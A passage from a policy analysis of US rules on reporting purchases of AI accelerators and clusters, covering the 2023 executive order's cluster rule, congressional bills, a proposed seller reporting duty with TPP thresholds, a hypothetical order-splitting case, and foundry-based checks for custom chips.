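Expiring licences would be more effective, because the dealer's customer's machines would stop working within 90 days. In some countries, however, the vendor may have to keep renewing them for a while. American bankruptcy law, for example, generally prevents a supplier from ending a contract just because its customer has gone bankrupt.

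The best time to deal with this is before delivery, when the bank still needs the vendor's cooperation. The vendor can ask the bank to agree in writing to warn it before taking the machines, and to sell them only to buyers who pass the same checks as Meranti. It can also ask for the right to match any offer. The bank may complain that these terms make its collateral less valuable, but a machine without a compiler or spare parts would be worth little to an honest buyer anyway.

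Alternatively, the vendor can lease the systems, as Cerebras is doing with AWS. The vendor then still owns them and can take them back, although a bankruptcy court may make it wait. Leasing ties up a lot of money because the vendor pays for the machines long before the rent covers their cost. A small vendor might therefore lease only to new customers such as Meranti, and sell to those that have already let its inspectors in a few times.

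## Sales that never cross a border

If Meranti's hall were in Texas, the seller could skip most of these steps, because a sale from one American state to another isn't an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. It could ship the 48 systems from California without a licence, an end-user certificate or questions about Meranti's customers.

The buyer's parent company makes little difference. If a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary buys the system for a building in Texas, nobody exports anything, so neither the headquarters test nor section 744.24 applies.

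### Where the law still applies at home

A seller can't sell a machine to an American buyer if it knows the buyer will export it illegally, so BIS's red flags matter for domestic orders too. Treasury Department sanctions forbid Americans to deal with people and companies on the department's list of blocked parties, wherever the sale takes place. The EAR also restrict how Americans can help some foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services, even if those Americans supply no controlled goods.

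Under another exception, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A Chinese engineer in Texas who only runs programs on a wafer-scale system receives neither, but one who gets the chip's design files might be receiving controlled technology.

All of these exceptions concern foreign countries or blocked parties. They do not apply to an American developer that buys machines for its own use in the United States, however many it buys.

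### The reporting rule for large clusters

The US government has tried once to make the holders of large clusters declare them. The executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report it, including its location and computing power. BIS set out the details in a proposed rule of September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

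A cluster would count if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second on dense data. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster at that computing threshold would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which developers had to report a training run.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only half as many at 8 bits, and BIS didn't specify a bit length. A threshold in TPP would avoid this problem. At the lower dense estimate, 8,000 of Cerebras's current wafers would reach the 10²⁰ threshold and draw about 184 megawatts before cooling, roughly a quarter of the capacity that OpenAI has committed to buy from Cerebras.

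The connection-speed criterion is hard to apply to wafer-scale systems such as the CS-3, whose Ethernet links carry 100 gigabits a second each. If BIS measured each link separately, an owner could argue that no number of CS-3s would make a cluster, but a group of them might count as one if BIS added up each system's links.

Companies would email BIS every quarter about clusters they had or planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the companies would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or training runs. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies.

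The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from "any person" to assess whether American industry can support national defense. BIS had already used this power in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had finished its rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A tracking page still lists the rule as a proposal. A later president could try again under the same act, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

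The rule would have covered on-premises machines, which cloud screening misses. But only the holder would have had to report, so BIS would have had no seller's record to compare with the holder's report.

### What came after the order

Congress came closest to imposing a duty on domestic sellers before the order was revoked. In April 2024, four senators proposed that companies selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware should report large acquisitions and vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons" (AGORA, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024). The word "particularly" implies that sellers would have vetted American customers too.

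The bill that followed in December, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), was narrower. Sellers of chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090 would have had to collect the customer's name, its beneficial owners and where it would use the product, but only when dealing with foreign persons. The bill treated any company organized under American law as a U.S. person, so a Chinese company could have avoided the check by buying through a Delaware subsidiary.

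The bill would also have required owners of data centers capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to report each site's location and owner. Violators would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. AIP's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after the bill's introduction, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

More recent chip bills have focused on exports. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* would require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The proposed GAIN AI Act (Congressional Record, 2025) would give American buyers priority by restricting exports to countries of concern while Americans were waiting for the same chips, but it would not require those buyers to declare their purchases.

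Proposals for domestic AI safety law mostly regulate developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes a federal framework for companies that build the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which such a law would cover.

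State laws and bills follow the same pattern. Laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere concentrate on developers' published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

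In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that only runs finished models has no such duty, however many machines it owns. Separate EU energy rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment (about 22 CS-3 systems) to report their electricity use each year, but not which accelerators they have.

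American lawmakers have similar ideas. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill that would make operators disclose who owns their data centers and how much energy and water they use. Another bill, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. The bills respond to worries about electricity costs and the environment, but they could also give officials a list of large sites.

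AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### Designing a duty on sellers

American law already puts a comparable duty on sellers of chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs. These sellers must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. For many of the chemicals, the duty depends on a customer's total purchases over a month, so splitting an order into small deliveries doesn't avoid it.

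For accelerators, the period would have to be much longer because the machines last for years. A seller could count everything a buyer had bought from it in the past five years. It would have to treat all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, because otherwise a developer could set up a new subsidiary for each order.

Two thresholds would work better than one. Each seller would report any buyer whose purchases from it exceeded 12,000,000 TPP, the figure BIS already uses in section 744.24. The government would add up the reports from all sellers and investigate any buyer whose total exceeded 120,000,000 TPP. This second threshold equals about 7,580 H100s, or between 500 and 600 of Cerebras's current wafers at the dense estimates. A cluster of that size running at 40% of peak speed for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the training threshold in the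 2023 order.

These numbers would need regular revision as chips improve. The law should also require performance figures for dense computation, because a buyer would reach the higher threshold with only 60 wafers at Cerebras's advertised speed.

Each report could fit on a page or two:

- the buyer, its ultimate parent and anyone who owns at least 25% of it
- the model, number and serial numbers of the machines, with their combined TPP
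- the address where the seller will install them
- who is paying, and any lender with a claim on the machines
- who will operate them and who will use them
- whether the buyer expects to train models, run them or rent out capacity

The seller would file the report 30 days before delivery. That should rarely delay a large order, because the buyer usually has to prepare a building first. If sellers only kept records for officials to request later, nobody would add up a buyer's purchases until there was already a reason to suspect that buyer.

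The grounds for refusing a sale should be narrow. A seller should refuse if the buyer won't identify its owners or gives answers the seller knows are false. Vague suspicion shouldn't be enough, because sellers may have commercial reasons to refuse. Cerebras, for example, competes with cloud companies that might want to buy its systems.

Congress would also have to decide whether officials could stop a sale to an American company that had broken no law. The December 2024 bill would have let them block the release of a dangerous model, but not the sale of a machine. If Congress did let officials stop such a sale, the buyer should be told why and get a quick appeal, since a delay of several months could ruin a small developer.

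A lease should count as a sale when the customer controls the machine. Otherwise developers would avoid the sales rules by leasing what they used to buy. Applied to Cerebras's agreement with AWS, this means Cerebras would report AWS as the operator, and AWS would have to check its own cloud customers. If the vendor keeps control, cloud rules should apply instead.

Anyone who resells reportable machines should have to file the same report as the original seller. The duty should also apply when machines change owners through a merger, a bankruptcy or the repayment of a debt. Owners would need to report machines they scrapped, or their totals would still include hardware that no longer existed.

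### One developer, three vendors

Suppose an American developer called Tern Labs wants to buy about 300 million TPP without attracting attention. It knows that officials investigate buyers of more than 120 million, so it divides the purchase among three vendors and spreads the orders over two and a half years.

| Order | Buyer named in the contract | Machines | TPP (million) | Running total (million) |
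|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Tern Labs | 6,500 GPUs equal to the H100 | 102.9 | 102.9 |
| June 2028 | Tern Compute, a subsidiary | 480 wafer-scale systems like the CS-3 | 96.0 | 198.9 |
| October 2029 | Grayling Leasing, an investor-owned company that will lease the machines to Tern | 10,000 accelerators equal to the SambaNova SN40L | 102.1 | 301.0 |

No single vendor sells Tern as much as 120 million TPP. If sellers reported only sales above that threshold, the government would never hear about the purchases, even though Tern would end up with two and a half times that amount.

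When reporting starts at 12 million TPP, the government receives reports of all three orders. It can't connect them by the buyers' names, because the buyers are three separate companies. Adding up purchases by ultimate parent puts Tern over the threshold in June 2028, but only if the count goes back more than a year. The third buyer doesn't share an owner with the other two, so officials can connect its order to Tern only if Grayling names the company that will use the machines.

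Grayling might leave Tern's name out. Officials could then compare delivery addresses, lenders and the people who signed the contracts. If all three orders went to the same industrial park, the link would be fairly easy to find. If Grayling put its machines in another state and Tern used them over a network, officials would probably need Grayling's lease or payment records.

Antitrust law would make it hard for the vendors to do this matching themselves. Heim and Egan suggest that cloud providers reduce this problem by sending such information only to the government, and hardware sellers could do the same.

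Tern could also try to stay below the reporting threshold. It would need at least 26 orders, each below 12 million TPP, and no buyer could order from the same vendor twice. With three vendors, that means at least nine buyers with no apparent connection to one another. Congress could make it an offense to split orders to avoid a report, as it has done for cash deposits.

Tern would lose some performance by using three kinds of machine. Each needs its own software, and a single training run across all of them would be very difficult. Tern could much more easily train on the GPUs and use the other machines to run finished models or generate training data. It would do better to buy identical GPUs through three server makers and connect them into one cluster. Serial numbers from the chip's manufacturer would help officials spot this.

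Many honest developers also buy from several vendors, because they want different kinds of machines or can't get enough from one supplier. A total above the threshold should therefore lead to questions about the cluster. Tern would deserve a penalty only if it had lied or deliberately avoided a report.

### Whether the duty is worth having

This duty is fairly easy to enforce because there are few sellers and the orders are large. A developer can't buy thousands of advanced accelerators from ordinary shops, and each big purchase already involves lawyers, engineers and a delivery address. The government could build up a "register of top AI chip owners", to use the term from *The AI regulator's toolbox*, an online guide to AI policy ideas.

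The register would be particularly useful if cloud providers had to screen their customers. A developer that disliked the screening could leave and buy its own machines. The cloud provider's records would end there, but the seller's report would show the purchase. If a model later caused serious harm, officials would also know which companies had enough hardware to have trained it.

Reports on domestic sales could help catch smugglers too. In the Gatekeeper case, officials could have visited the installation addresses on large orders and asked to see the machines running. But a buyer could get about $38 million worth of H100s, at smugglers' prices, before the seller had to report anything, so a careful smuggler could avoid being reported by placing smaller orders.

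The main weakness is that a seller can tell little from a purchase about how the machines will be used. The same cluster could be used to design medicines, run a shopping assistant or train a model that helps people break into computers. This is a strong argument against asking sellers to judge whether a customer's plans are safe, but a much weaker one against reporting who owns the machines, since the government can ask about their use later.

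Companies would also worry about keeping orders secret, because a large order can reveal when a developer plans to train its next model, and a rival or investor could profit from knowing this. BIS called the information covered by its 2024 proposal "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act. A seller's report would need the same protection. Public disclosure, as in the bill Edwards describes, makes sense for water use but would be risky for a list of clusters and their locations.

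Small vendors would find the duty harder than Nvidia would, because they would have to set up a reporting system for only a few sales. The reporting threshold helps, since a vendor of chips like Groq's first generation could sell a buyer 2,000 of them before having to report. Vendors would still have to track each buyer and its parent for five years. A government website that matched company names to ultimate parents would save them much of that work.

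American vendors might fear losing business to foreign rivals that don't have to report. Congress could solve this for machines used in the United States by making the importer file the report. But a developer could put a foreign-made cluster in another country, with no American seller or importer involved. A duty on the cluster's holder would work better in that case, because it could cover an American company's foreign branches, as the 2024 cluster rule would have.

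A reporting duty seems justified if it stays this limited. It would let officials check what holders declare, which the 2023 order gave them no way to do. A broad duty to refuse suspicious domestic buyers would be much harder to justify, because sellers would have to guess at a company's future plans and would face little penalty for turning away an honest buyer.

### Developers that design their own chips

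Some of the biggest developers don't need an outside vendor for their accelerators. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and trains its models on them. Amazon has its Trainium chips. If a reporting duty covered only vendors selling finished AI systems, these companies could build very large clusters without triggering a report.

An outside seller is sometimes involved earlier in the process. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps Google turn its designs into finished TPUs and supplies them. Congress could make such companies report custom chips as well as standard products. But a developer could do this work itself and order directly from a foundry, so a reporting requirement for design partners might encourage the largest developers to stop using them.

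The foundry is harder to avoid, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. It knows how many silicon wafers it has processed for each customer. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. About 130 wafers would reach the threshold of 120 million TPP if every chip worked and performed like an H100, or about 250 if half were faulty. A program to build accelerators for a large data center would therefore pass the threshold quickly.

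The foundry's records are less useful for finding the finished machines, because other companies may package the chips and put them into servers. Foundries must also apply a presumption to advanced chips, but this doesn't produce a count of accelerators in American data centers.

Many of the foundries are also abroad, especially in Taiwan, so Congress would probably find it easier to make the American designer report its foundry orders and to check those reports against customs records. Chips made and packaged in the United States would have no customs record, so officials would need the domestic factory's figures instead.

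The remaining option is to check the facility where the developer runs the chips. The 2023 order would have covered this case, because it applied to anyone who acquired, "developed" or possessed a large cluster. The developer knows how many chips it has and what it does with them, so it can give a much fuller account than the foundry can.

A large data center is also hard to hide, since it needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. But the electricity company can't tell from its meter whether a building contains TPUs or ordinary servers. A threshold based on power could miss important clusters. Six hundred CS-3 systems would reach 120 million TPP while drawing about 14 megawatts, far below the 50 megawatts in the environmental reporting bill. More efficient chips would reach the same TPP with even less power.

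Facility rules can go beyond reporting. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards. This would affect developers that make their own chips as much as those that buy them. It would also stop many harmless projects and do nothing about machines in existing buildings.

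A less drastic approach is to compare the developer's declaration with the foundry's records. Suppose a developer declares 20,000 accelerators, each the size of an H100, but its foundry has processed 2,000 wafers for that design. Those wafers should have produced about 120,000 working chips, or 60,000 if half were faulty. The missing chips might be in storage, in another country or with a customer, and the developer should have records to show which. If it doesn't, inspectors can visit its data centers and count the accelerators.
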